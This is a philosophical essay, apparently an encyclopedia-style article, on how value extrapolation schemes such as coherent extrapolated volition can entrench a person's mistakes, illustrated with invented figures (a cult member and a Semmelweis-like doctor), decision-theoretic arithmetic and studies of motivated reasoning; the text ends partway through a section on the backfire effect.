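# Safeguards against entrenched error in value extrapolation

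## Value extrapolation and how it can entrench a mistake

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would value if they knew more and reasoned better. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be wrong about what they should value, even if nothing outside them settles the matter. In AI safety it is a proposal for what a very capable system should aim at, since a system that carried out people's literal requests would carry out their errors too. The procedure starts from the original person, before any improvement, and ends with an idealized self, a hypothetical later version of that person whose values the procedure takes as its result. It therefore begins with the original person's mistakes. Better information corrects many of them, but some affect how a person takes in information, and these may survive the improvement or even become stronger.

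In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done as he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating here means correcting one of Fred's false beliefs and changing nothing else about him. The result is so close to the actual Fred that most people would simply say he wants box B.

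Answering harder questions takes more than correcting one belief. Yudkowsky goes on to make Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education. He would have to learn whole disciplines, face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and give up many of his people's beliefs. Yudkowsky leaves open whether today's Fred would recognize the man he would become.

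### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies value extrapolation to everyone alive. A superintelligent system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would then act on those wishes to the extent that they agree.

"Knew more" covers the diamond example. "Thought faster" covers a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to include thinking better. "Were more the people we wished we were" brings in a person's wishes about their own character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes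 never justifies killing. Fred would reject the plan if he hated Steve less, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" adds other people, because nobody forms their values in isolation and social influence is part of what makes people nicer.

Under the rest of the definition, the system acts only where the extrapolation converges and different people's wishes cohere, and it extrapolates those wishes the way people want them extrapolated. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point that could replace itself if extrapolated humanity preferred something else.

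When a reader asked how anyone would extrapolate a mind, he described inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. The system would approximate the outcome. The essay describes the goal but not how to engineer it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, calls CEV far too challenging for a first attempt at machine intelligence, partly because even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

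In the Steve example, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy. Yudkowsky mentions in passing that Fred will come to realize that his people's story about such beings is a myth. The example assumes that this happens as Fred grows, which would be true of many people but may not be true of everyone.

### Correcting a means and changing an end

CEV rests on a view about what makes anything valuable, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values*. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would hold certain evaluative attitudes towards it, such as judgements, desires, commitments and plans, after some idealization procedure. The words "and because" distinguish the view from belief in objective value. Someone who believes in objective value could agree that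 a fully informed person would value what is good, since its goodness would be among the facts they had learned. An idealizing subjectivist instead holds that the thing is valuable because the idealized self values it. Carlsmith describes the view as something like his best guess, but doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard.

The diamond case makes the view look easier than it is, because Fred wants a diamond both before and after the extrapolation, which corrects only his means of getting it. Carlsmith lists eight cases that draw people to the view, and by his count basically one of them is like this. Alfred's end, by contrast, would change. He wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a non-conscious robot made by mischievous aliens, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she did not want this. No fact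 about the colleague will settle that conflict, so the procedure has to side with one part of Harriet against another.

When an end changes in this way, it is hard to say whether the procedure improved the person or merely altered them. Carlsmith compares people with a robot whose programmers wrote its goal in a known place, so that anyone could make it cleverer and check that the goal was still there. Human beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, and on the subjectivist view a person's values are whatever the right procedure produces. Ricky Loynd (2007) makes a related complaint in a forum comment on extrapolating volition. The method depends on separating goals from beliefs, so that the system can keep the goals and substitute its own correct beliefs. But most human goals contain further layers of belief, and a system that kept removing them would end up with raw biological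 drives, so someone has to decide where it should stop.

### Entrenchment

Mara, an invented example, belongs to a sect. She believes that its founder can foresee the future, though he can't, and her teachers have taught her that doubt is a test. She wants to give the sect everything she owns and raise her children in it. Some of what she wants is a means to an end, like box A. For example, she obeys the founder because she thinks he knows what is coming. But after years in the sect, she may also value faithfulness for its own sake, and then correcting her belief about the founder does not settle what happens to the rest of what she wants.

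Each clause of CEV can go wrong with Mara. She gains more knowledge through failed prophecies and outsiders' arguments, but her teachers have taught her to see these as tests. With more time to think, she can find an explanation for every failure. She wishes she doubted less, so making her more like the person she wishes she were removes the doubts that might have freed her. If she grows up farther together with other members, she gets more of the same teaching, and if she does so with outsiders, she hears testimony she has already learned to discount. Yudkowsky insists that extrapolation start from the "foothills of your current self" and take its first idea of wisdom from the person's own judgement, which for Mara means starting from the idea that wisdom is trust in the founder.

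This is entrenchment, in which a mistake becomes harder to correct as the person learns more or reflects further. Plain stubbornness is a milder problem. Yudkowsky describes an adamant Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond is in box B, but who would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. That Fred would lose his confidence when he opened the box, whereas Mara already has an explanation for why it is empty.

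In *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) draws a distinction that applies to both. People in an epistemic bubble do not hear other voices, while people in an echo chamber have learned to distrust them. Exposure to evidence can shatter a bubble, but it may reinforce an echo chamber. Echo chambers discredit outsiders and leave members dependent on approved sources, a method Nguyen likens to some accounts of cult indoctrination. Members may reason conscientiously, but their surroundings will still misdirect their reasoning.

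Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara starts out 90 per cent sure that the founder is a true prophet, which is odds of nine to one. She thinks an outsider would argue against a true prophet with probability 0.95, and against an ordinary man with probability 0.8. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising confidence in the light of evidence, she multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, each time an outsider argues against him. After ten arguments, if she counts each as separate evidence, her odds are about fifty to one, or 98 per cent. At the start, a fact ten times likelier if the founder was an ordinary man would have brought her below even odds, but now it would have to be more than fifty times likelier. Mara has applied the formula correctly, but the two probabilities she learned from her teachers are faulty, and hearing more arguments doesn't correct them.

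Several writers have argued that this sort of resistance can be rational from the believer's own point of view. *When Rituals Fail*, a 2025 review, reports Gershman's proposal that people with very strong prior beliefs can rationally add a hypothesis to explain a failure. For example, when a rainmaking ritual brings no rain, they infer that someone in the community has broken a taboo. In *From belief polarization to echo chambers*, Begby (2022) argues that generally rational responses to agreement and disagreement can make people's beliefs diverge. If so, making Mara a more consistent reasoner is not enough to help her.

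Real believers seem less protected from counterevidence than Mara. *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*, a 2025 study, found that belief rose more after successful prayers than it fell after failures. It lists "prayer failures test faith", which is close to Mara's doctrine, among the explanations that might protect belief, but its results indicate that most followers lack complete protection against such failures. *Thinking about Believing* (2024) describes the wider experimental record as mixed, with some people keeping or strengthening a belief despite counterevidence and others revising it. Mara is therefore a hard case and perhaps an uncommon one, but CEV still has to deal with her because it extrapolates everyone's volition.

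Entrenchment differs from path dependence, in which the same person can reach different values by different reflection paths, or sequences of facts, arguments and experiences. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who meets a partner fond of the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Meeting someone else might have led to different values, with no mistake on either path. Mara's error, however, could harden on every path she might take, which would be entrenchment without path dependence.

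Some people also lock in their values on purpose. Carlsmith imagines a person who would choose to close off inquiry and keep certain falsehoods in place. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a political version, in which fanatics might use superintelligent AI to make their rule permanent. Mara has made no such choice. She listens to arguments, weighs them as she has learned to, and would probably describe herself as open-minded.

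One simple remedy is to tell Mara the truth. If "knew more" means that she comes to believe what the system believes, she will believe that the founder has no gift. Arbital describes people as knowing everything the AI knew, which can be read this way. This may well correct her belief about the gift, but it may also leave in place the distrust of doubt that grew up around that belief. It also depends on the system, or whoever built it, having the facts right.

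### Jonas and the four safeguards

Jonas, who is also fictional, is a doctor who insists that unwashed hands spread fever. He is right, but all his colleagues disagree. He wants every ward to make its doctors wash their hands.

Jonas is modeled on Ignaz Semmelweis, who joined the Vienna General Hospital's maternity clinic in 1846. Medical students attended births in one division and midwives in the other, and *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis* (2024) puts the maternal death rate in the students' division at three times the midwives'. Semmelweis greatly reduced mortality with chlorine handwashing. According to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, the influential obstetrician Charles Meigs nevertheless rejected the idea of contagion, Ede Flórián Birly blamed bowel infections, and Carl Braun blamed miasma, or bad air. A designer who took the known facts from these authorities would have treated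 Jonas's one important true belief as an error and removed it.

From the outside, Jonas looks much like Mara. Both persist when others tell them they are wrong, and both can explain the disagreement away. Mara thinks the outsiders are testing her, while Jonas thinks his colleagues cannot bear to admit that they have been killing their patients. Jonas's explanation has some basis. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (2025) points out that accepting Semmelweis's results would have made physicians responsible for thousands of deaths. But the same paper traces much of the resistance to Semmelweis's premature hypothesis and to published miscalculations. Someone can be right about handwashing and still argue for it badly, so flaws in a person's reasoning do not show whether they are more like Jonas or Mara.

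A rule that made both of them defer to their critics would free Mara and silence Jonas. A rule that protected every firm conviction would do the reverse. A good safeguard has to free Mara without silencing Jonas, and there are four main candidates:

- Debiasing changes how a person weighs evidence and argument before the procedure gives them more of it.
- Sampling runs many reflection paths from the same original person, in the hope that some lead out of the mistake or that disagreement between them exposes it.
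- Thresholds on convergence and coherence allow action only where one person's paths, or different people's extrapolated values, agree closely enough, and Yudkowsky's measures of spread, muddle and distance are an early attempt at them.
- Endorsement tests let the original person inspect the result, or a step towards it, and accept or reject it, much as Yudkowsky's Last Judge would inspect the final outcome once and answer yes or no.

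All four leave open who supplies the standard by which Mara is deluded and Jonas is not. That standard is hard to take from medicine. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, a psychiatric paper, discusses Heaven's Gate, a sect in which 39 people killed themselves because they believed their souls would board a spaceship, and classes their beliefs as rigid but "non-delusional". Finlay Malcolm's *The Rationality of Fundamentalist Belief* starts from the observation that fundamentalists' beliefs can seem quite reasonable. If the standard comes from whoever designs the procedure, the safeguard is only as good as the designer's own beliefs.

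Yudkowsky saw the danger in that. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and honestly fear their own errors, asks what he would advise them to do, and resolves to do the same. He would not want them to write their convictions into the machine, so he cannot write in his own. We can examine a safeguard fairly in the same way, whether or not a neutral standard for delusion exists, by imagining Mara's teachers or Jonas's colleagues using it. Yudkowsky chose to extrapolate, hoping that a better-informed self "might be able to leap out of his fundamental errors", but in Mara's case the extrapolation may preserve the error.

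## Debiasing a person's reasoning before adding knowledge

The argument for debiasing Mara before teaching her is that new facts affect her conclusions only through how she weighs them, so a fault in her weighing distorts whatever she learns afterwards. CEV does not separate the two steps, and its definition lists "knew more" first. Knowledge is provably at worst useless to an agent who reasons correctly, which can make putting knowledge first look safe, but the proof depends on conditions that Mara does not meet.

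### When free information helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who updates correctly never lowers her expected utility by looking at free information before she acts. Expected utility is the value of an act's possible outcomes, averaged using the probabilities the agent gives them. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. The agent chooses among acts, is unsure which of several hypotheses is true, and can make an observation before choosing. Write Hᵢ for the hypotheses, Eₖ for the possible results of the observation, and uᵢⱼ for the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true. Her two plans then have these values:

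- Act now: maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ
- Observe first: Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The expressions differ only in the position of "max". An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each result, instead of one act to cover every result. Looking first is therefore worth at least as much as acting now, and it is worth more unless a single act would be best whatever she saw.

The second expression assumes that when the agent sees a result, she adopts the probabilities she already held conditional on that result and chooses the best act by them. Philosophers call this way of updating conditionalization. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain, but they too must follow a fixed updating rule. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the other conditions.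 Getting the information must take no resources, and the agent's choice must not change how likely the hypotheses are. Her starting probabilities must meet certain technical conditions, and she must be consistent over time.

In this invented example, a biased reasoner ends up worse off by gathering evidence. Mara is thinking of giving her house to a sect, and she puts the odds that its founder is a prophet at nine to one. The gift is worth 1 to her if he is a prophet and is a loss of 16 if he is not, so she should give only at odds above sixteen to one, and for now she keeps the house. She can read two independent reports on his predictions. Each report has a 2/3 probability of being favorable if he is a prophet and a 1/3 probability if he is not. If she weighs them correctly, two favorable reports raise her odds to thirty-six to one and she gives the house away, but with any other result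 she keeps it. Reading the reports is then worth about 0.22 to her, calculated from her initial probabilities.

Now suppose she ignores contrary reports. One report of each kind should leave her at nine to one, but she moves to eighteen to one and gives the house away. Reading the reports is now worth about −0.09, so she would have done better not to read them.

Good's theorem does not apply to this Mara, because she departs from her own conditional probabilities. The Mara who heard ten outsiders and grew surer is a harder case, because she followed her probabilities exactly and they were wrong. The theorem does apply to her, but it covers only the gains she should expect given her own probabilities. Torsell describes two arguments about repeated bets by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who anticipated Good in 1931. The first concludes that more evidence leads to actual gains at least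 as large, but it assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies of the events. The second drops that assumption and concludes only that the bettor's expected gains, by her own probabilities, would be at least as large. A designer who wants knowledge to improve Mara's life needs the first result, but its assumption fails because her teachers left her with probabilities that do not match the real frequencies.

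### Refining values

London and Mohseni prove a parallel theorem for agents who are unsure about their own values. Their agent examines an option more closely and notices different ways of carrying it out. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange and see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. Then they notice that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind.

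In the single-agent version of the argument, the agent currently values her best option at U. Reflection will divide this option into two versions worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability she would then give to the first version if she took the option. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions. The Refinement Reflection Principle requires her present valuation to equal the one she expects to have after reflection, so U is the expected value of qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂. Refinement uncertainty requires her to think that u₁ and u₂ might differ. The larger of two different numbers is greater than any average that gives some weight to both, so she expects to do better by reflecting and then picking the better version.

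Suppose Mara values raising her children in the sect at 10. She thinks one of two ways of doing it, perhaps with an outside school, is worth 12 and the other 8, but she has not worked out which is which and considers each equally likely to be the better one. Reflection lets her choose the version worth 12. London and Mohseni also show that further rounds of reflection keep raising expected value if each round meets the same conditions, although an agent for whom each round takes effort should stop when the next gain is no longer worth that effort.

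That sounds like a case for long reflection, which value extrapolation supplies. London and Mohseni do not discuss biased agents, but Mara could easily break their reflection principle. Her teachers have warned her that thinking about leaving will make it start to look attractive, and that this is how temptation works. She therefore expects to value leaving more after reflection than she does now, but sees no reason to raise her present valuation to match, which the principle forbids.

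A bias she does not foresee causes a different problem. Suppose reflection unexpectedly makes her overrate whatever the founder recommends. She can still meet both assumptions, but London and Mohseni's proof does not protect her, because it measures the gain by the values she expects to hold afterwards. They also limit the theorem to making a person's existing commitments more precise, and exclude experiences that transform her preferences. Choosing a school for her children fits within that limit, but ceasing to value obedience probably does not.

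### How discounting contrary evidence hardens an error

Most real bias is milder than ignoring contrary evidence altogether. Suppose Mara, again starting at odds of nine to one, meets 100 independent items of evidence, 60 against the founder and 40 for him. Each should change her odds by a factor of 2, but she gives favorable items their full weight and contrary items only a fraction *a* of theirs.

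This is easiest to follow in base-2 logarithms, where doubling the odds adds 1 and halving them subtracts 1. The 40 favorable items add 40 and the 60 contrary ones subtract 60*a*, so her log-odds change by 40 − 60*a*.

| Weight given to contrary items (*a*) | Change in log₂-odds | Mara's final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair weighing) | −20 | about 116,500 to 1 against the founder |
| 0.8 | −8 | about 28 to 1 against |
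| 2/3 | 0 | 9 to 1 for |
| 0.5 | +10 | 9,216 to 1 for |
| 0.25 | +25 | about 300 million to 1 for |

Below *a* = 2/3, studying evidence that refutes a falsehood makes Mara more confident in it. At *a* = 0.5, every further hundred items of this evidence multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1,024. At *a* = 0.8 she is still biased, but she will reach the truth if she keeps reading, and she needs knowledge more than debiasing.

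The tipping point depends on how one-sided the evidence is. If a share *p* of the items is contrary, the tipping point is (1 − *p*)/*p*. With 80 contrary items in 100, Mara's error would harden only if she discounted them to below a quarter of their weight, but with 55, a discount to about 0.8 would be enough. Evidence that arrives in weak pieces tends to be closely balanced, as in the second case. If the founder is an ordinary man and each item, favorable or contrary, shifts the odds by a factor of *r*, then in the long run there are *r* contrary items for each favorable one, and the tipping point is 1/*r*. For items that shift the odds by a factor of 1.1, it is about 0.91. A slight bias in weighing many weak considerations can therefore entrench a mistake, and a long extrapolation would supply many of them.

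Jonas discounts contrary items too. Suppose his odds are also nine to one, and 60 of the 100 things he hears are colleagues' objections to handwashing. If each objection should halve his odds, he is as biased as Mara. But colleagues who repeat one professor's opinion have not given him 60 independent reasons, and a designer who restored every objection to full weight would talk him out of handwashing. In the calculation, *a* is a fraction of the correct weight, so someone has to determine what that weight is.

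### When the order matters

If a procedure correctly sets *a* to 1 before Mara sees the 100 items, she ends with odds of about 116,500 to one against the founder. If she first studies them at *a* = 0.5, she reaches the debiasing step with odds of 9,216 to one in his favor. The effect of debiasing her at that point depends on what she has kept.

If Mara has kept the items, the order makes no difference. She reviews them, gives the contrary ones their full weight, and reaches the same odds as before, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives the same total. Good's work supports this review. According to Torsell, Good answered the complaint that he had dealt only with new evidence by treating a person's stored evidence as a record, so that consulting it counts as an observation. Consulting the record is worthwhile as long as doing so has practically no downside. For Mara it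 may well have one, because she believes that reopening a settled question is a failure of faith.

If she has kept only her conclusion, as people mostly do, her odds are still 9,216 to one when she starts reasoning fairly. She would need about 66 more items in the same mix to return to even odds. An ordinary person might come across them, but an extrapolation that aims at full information has already shown her everything relevant, so there may be no new evidence left to correct her.

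Debiasing first does not fully solve this, because her original odds of nine to one also came from evidence she weighed badly as a child. A hundred new items would outweigh those odds, but ten in the same mix would only lower them to 2.25 to one, and she would still believe. A careful procedure would recover as much of that early evidence as it could. Values are even harder to correct. If Mara spends forty simulated years as a devout member, she may come to love people and practices for their own sake, and there is no stored evidence she can re-weigh to undo that.

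A machine that runs the extrapolation could avoid much of the trouble by saving the original Mara and starting again with corrected weights. But it needs a way to detect that a restart is necessary. It can't find this out by asking the Mara who has learned everything at *a* = 0.5, because she is extremely confident and sees nothing wrong with her reasoning.

### Two procedures that put knowledge first

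In the eighth question of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader worries that the best volition might belong to a rare few, and that most people would share it only once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replies that asking what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser is circular. You can, however, ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask the self who is wiser by that definition to choose the next one. He says the order of evaluation cannot be recursive, but it "can iterate into a steady state".

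Knowledge and speed therefore come before any correction of judgement. Yudkowsky describes faster thinking as giving existing mental processes more computing power, so Mara would discount more items in less time. Suppose she meets a hundred items in each round and then resets *a* by her own idea of wisdom, trusting outsiders less if she has grown surer of the founder and more if she has grown less sure. If *a* starts at 0.5, the first round multiplies her odds by 1,024. She then lowers *a* to 0.25, the next round multiplies her odds by about 34 million, and *a* eventually settles at zero. If *a* starts at 0.8, the first round turns her against the founder, she raises *a*, and it settles at 1.

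Both end points are stable, so reaching one doesn't show that the process went well. The iteration has the advantage that no designer has to define wisdom for Mara, and it corrects her bias if it is mild, but it makes a strong bias stronger. Yudkowsky would track how far the extrapolated person moves from the original, but this could miss the error because a more devout Mara is not very far from the original Mara.

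He does put one filter early in the process. Before working out Fred's extrapolated volition, the system checks whether Fred wants a given desire included in it. A designer could ask Mara the same question about her habit of discounting outsiders, but she would say she wants to keep it.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), also began with information, but he relied on repetition and vividness to correct a person's desires. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that Brandt proposed defining "good" as rational to desire, meaning that one would desire it after "value-free reflection". He called this reflection cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures every relevant fact that could affect a particular desire, and some desires fade as a result. For example, someone whose parents punished play may have grown up disliking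 it, and might lose the dislike by repeatedly picturing that nobody will punish them now.

This has an advantage over giving Mara more arguments. If her fear of outsiders works like the dislike of play, repeated contact with the facts might weaken it directly, even before she gives those facts their full weight. But she might instead repeat her teachers' explanation to herself each time. Which happens depends on how people respond to repetition, and experiments on debiasing can help to settle that.

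But Brandt also has to say which facts the person pictures. In Velleman's summary, the person draws on logic, on "the propositions accepted by the science of [his] day" and on factual claims that publicly accessible evidence justifies. This works well for Mara, because the founder's gift is not part of the science of her day. But the science of Jonas's day holds that bad air spreads the fever, so he would have to picture that vividly and repeatedly. The mortality figures are publicly accessible evidence against it, so Brandt's sources of fact conflict, and somebody has to choose between them.

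Making an event vivid also involves choosing which details to picture. One can picture a failed prophecy through the families who sold their homes for it or the believers who sang together all night. Both pictures may be accurate, but they will affect Mara's desires differently.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the treatise *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, rejects the claim that Brandt's method contains no hidden values. It argues that the method assumes thinking is worth more than intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny more than spontaneity. The chapter then partly defends Brandt, arguing that rational dialogue is impossible without such values. That defense seems right for people who already want to reason about what to want, but it will not persuade Mara's teachers, who regard self-scrutiny about the founder as the problem.

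Another objection is that repetition might extinguish far too much, since almost any desire acquired through conditioning could in principle fade. Brandt replied, in a passage that *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes, that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition "would actually diminish it". The book answers that "would actually" still describes a hypothetical situation, so Brandt has not distinguished what would happen from what conceivably could. This answer seems too quick, because psychologists can gather evidence about what would happen to a desire under treatment, even though such claims are hypothetical.

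Brandt's reply creates a more serious difficulty when error is entrenched. According to Loeb (1995), Brandt proposes to treat as rational "all and only those desires" that survive the process. A desire might survive because it is sound or because years of training have made it very hard to remove, and Brandt's test cannot distinguish the two cases. If Mara's wish to obey is resistant enough to survive, it counts as rational.

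### Which corrections take a side

Neither procedure reliably lets a designer avoid debiasing Mara. If debiasing has to come first, the designer needs to know which corrections to make before adding knowledge without prejudging the facts or the right values.

Errors of logic and probability are the safest to correct first. Mara's teachers and Jonas's colleagues use the same arithmetic, and neither group would gain an advantage from a rule against self-contradiction. The rule would expose Mara's error if she agreed that a report should halve her odds but then adjusted them only half as far. But it would not determine how she should resolve the inconsistency. She could decide that the report never justified halving her odds, which would make her consistent while leaving her as devout as before.

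The case for consistency is also weaker for values than for beliefs. A person may care about both honesty and compassion and have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. London and Mohseni point out that on some ethical views, such as Kant's, it is wrong to set such a rate for certain values, so a designer who treats her reluctance to do so as a logical error is rejecting those views. They also show that she may not need a rate, because looking more closely at her options sometimes reveals one that is both more honest and more compassionate.

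When a person applies a double standard, she can supply the correct rule herself. Mara dismisses her founder's failed prophecies as tests, but laughs at a rival sect that does the same. A procedure could show her the evidence with the names removed, ask how much each item should count, and then hold her to her answers. If she says that a failed prophecy should halve anyone's odds, the correct weight comes from her, not the designer. Shown the figures for two unnamed wards, Jonas would presumably judge them as he does now, but some of his colleagues might have to change their minds.

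This looks like the most promising of the corrections, but a designer needs judgement to apply it. It is fair to discount a report because its author has a record of fraud, and removing the author's name would destroy that evidence, so the designer has to decide which details a fair reader needs. Mara may also defend the double standard by saying that the cases differ because her founder really is a prophet. And if her teachers have taught her to distrust outsiders even when they praise the founder, she has no double standard to find.

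Adding traits such as empathy and calm raises a different problem. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that when Brandt's agent chooses a utilitarian society, the main cause is the benevolence she already had, not the psychotherapy. If so, a designer who adds empathy has largely chosen the result. The designer might reply that empathy only helps a person see something she would otherwise miss. But if, as idealizing subjectivists hold, there is no independent truth about value for empathy to reveal, it isn't obvious what could justify adding it. The philosopher David Enoch has raised this difficulty as an objection to idealization in general.

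Yudkowsky considers a version of CEV that extrapolates compassion and leaves out hatred, but objects that preferring compassion is itself a human judgement. He would rather extrapolate people's ability to make that judgement, through their wish to be better people. This keeps the designer's preferences out of the extrapolation, but it would still rely on Mara's own wish, which is to doubt less.

Calming a person first is sometimes easier to justify because the person already has a rule against deciding in certain states. If Mara would never sign away a house while drunk or in a panic, a procedure that waits for those states to pass is following her own rule. Jonas has no such rule about his anger. He thinks anyone who has seen the wards ought to be angry, so a designer who calmed him first would be overruling his judgment.

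## What experiments show about knowledge, debiasing and false belief

Whether to debias Mara before teaching her depends partly on how people behave. Debiasing first matters less if someone who weighs evidence unfairly still gets nearer the truth as she learns more, and it is impossible if no treatment changes how she weighs evidence. Psychologists have tested both points, mostly by studying small changes of mind within a single session. Their results support debiasing first less clearly than the arithmetic does.

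### Skill and congenial conclusions

People who reason well might be better at defending their mistakes. Researchers usually cite *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) as evidence for this. In the study, 1,111 American adults interpreted a table of invented results. One version compared cities that had banned concealed handguns with cities that had not. Crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without one and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in about 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and about 84 per cent of the others, so by these figures the ban helped. A common mistake is to conclude that bans make crime worse because 223 is much the largest number. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer, and others saw them as results from a trial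 of a skin cream.

Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. The researchers also tested numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Among roughly the top tenth on that test, 75 per cent answered correctly when the table was about skin cream, but only 57 per cent did when it was about guns. Numeracy helped people a good deal when the right answer suited their politics, but very little when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues estimated that partisans who scored seven on the test were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it favored their side. For partisans who scored three, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between the gaps has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be small.

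Even at face value, this result is not quite entrenchment. The more numerate partisans read unwelcome data about as well as the others did, and the gap widened because skill helped only with welcome data. The experiment also measured how people read a single table, not what they believed about gun control afterwards.

The finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 2,355 Americans, using five political topics. The original researchers had suggested that earlier replications failed because their samples were unrepresentative, so the team checked with one of them that the new panel was representative enough. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped almost equally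 with welcome answers (coefficient 0.111) and unwelcome ones (0.110). On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the interaction was not statistically significant. The paper has at least one misprint, a confidence interval for numeracy's overall effect that excludes the estimate itself, but this does not affect the comparison between welcome and unwelcome answers.

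Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce the effect. One, in Australia, succeeded, six did not, and three had mixed results. One of the six unsuccessful attempts, Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), found that people in general leaned towards congenial answers, but did not find that the most numerate leaned further. Among the three with mixed results, the preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021), which had about 3,000 participants, found no general interaction between numeracy and politics.

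The question is still open. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults recruited online and found no such effect when they sorted people by political identity. The effect appeared when they sorted people by prior attitude to the issue, but they had analyzed 429 cases before registering their plan, and Stagnaro and colleagues, who also looked at prior beliefs, found nothing similar. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, a 2024 study, was inconclusive on whether numeracy changes how far people lean towards their own attitude.

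People do seem to read evidence more accurately when it favors their side, by about nine points in the largest American test here. Skill with numbers does not reliably increase this bias, but it doesn't remove it either. A more numerate Mara would probably read both favorable and unfavorable reports about the founder more accurately, but she would still read the favorable ones better. This makes "thought faster" less dangerous than it looked, but still a poor substitute for debiasing.

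Kahan and colleagues explain the lean by what a person stands to lose. An ordinary voter who is wrong about gun control suffers no harm from her error, because her opinion will not change the law, but if she disagrees with her friends she may lose their trust and sometimes her livelihood. Mara would lose nearly everyone she knows by disagreeing. If the explanation is right, a procedure might leave her reasoning alone and remove the penalty by letting her think where her teachers can never learn her conclusions. The same privacy could help Jonas's colleagues, who risk their standing, and the designer would not need to know who was right. This is untested, though, and Mara may by now disapprove of her own doubts so strongly that privacy makes no difference.

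### Education and polarized belief

The evidence on knowledge is less reassuring than the evidence on skill. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analyzed responses on six scientific topics from the General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, evolution and climate change, liberals and conservatives with more education or scientific knowledge disagreed more, though this did not hold for every measure of knowledge.

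On evolution, each step towards the conservative end of the scale went with lower odds of accepting the science, and among people with a science education the odds were a further 24 per cent lower per step. The corresponding figure for religious fundamentalism was 45 per cent. The pattern was much weaker for stem cell research, and the interactions with science education explained at most about 2 per cent of the variation that other factors had left unexplained. The effect was largest for climate change, but that analysis had only 141 respondents.

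The survey compares different people at one time, so it can't show that education changed anyone's views. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be better at finding reasons for what they already think, or may just be more confident, regardless of how much they know. They cite earlier studies in which people who merely thought they knew a lot were also more polarized, which the first explanation doesn't account for. If learning makes Mara better at arguing for the founder, a procedure has to change how she argues. If it makes her overconfident, regular feedback on how often she is wrong might be enough.

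The same data also give some support for putting knowledge first. People with higher science literacy were more likely overall to accept the evidence on the Big Bang, evolution and nanotechnology. Education did not widen the gap on nanotechnology and genetically modified food, which are controversial but have not become markers of political or religious identity. Mara's belief in the founder is strongly tied to her identity, so it is probably more like the topics on which education did widen the gap.

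### Corrections that do not backfire

Some psychologists once thought that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. In a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. Nyhan and Reifler called this the backfire effect. Mara, who grows surer every time an outsider argues with her, is an extreme case.

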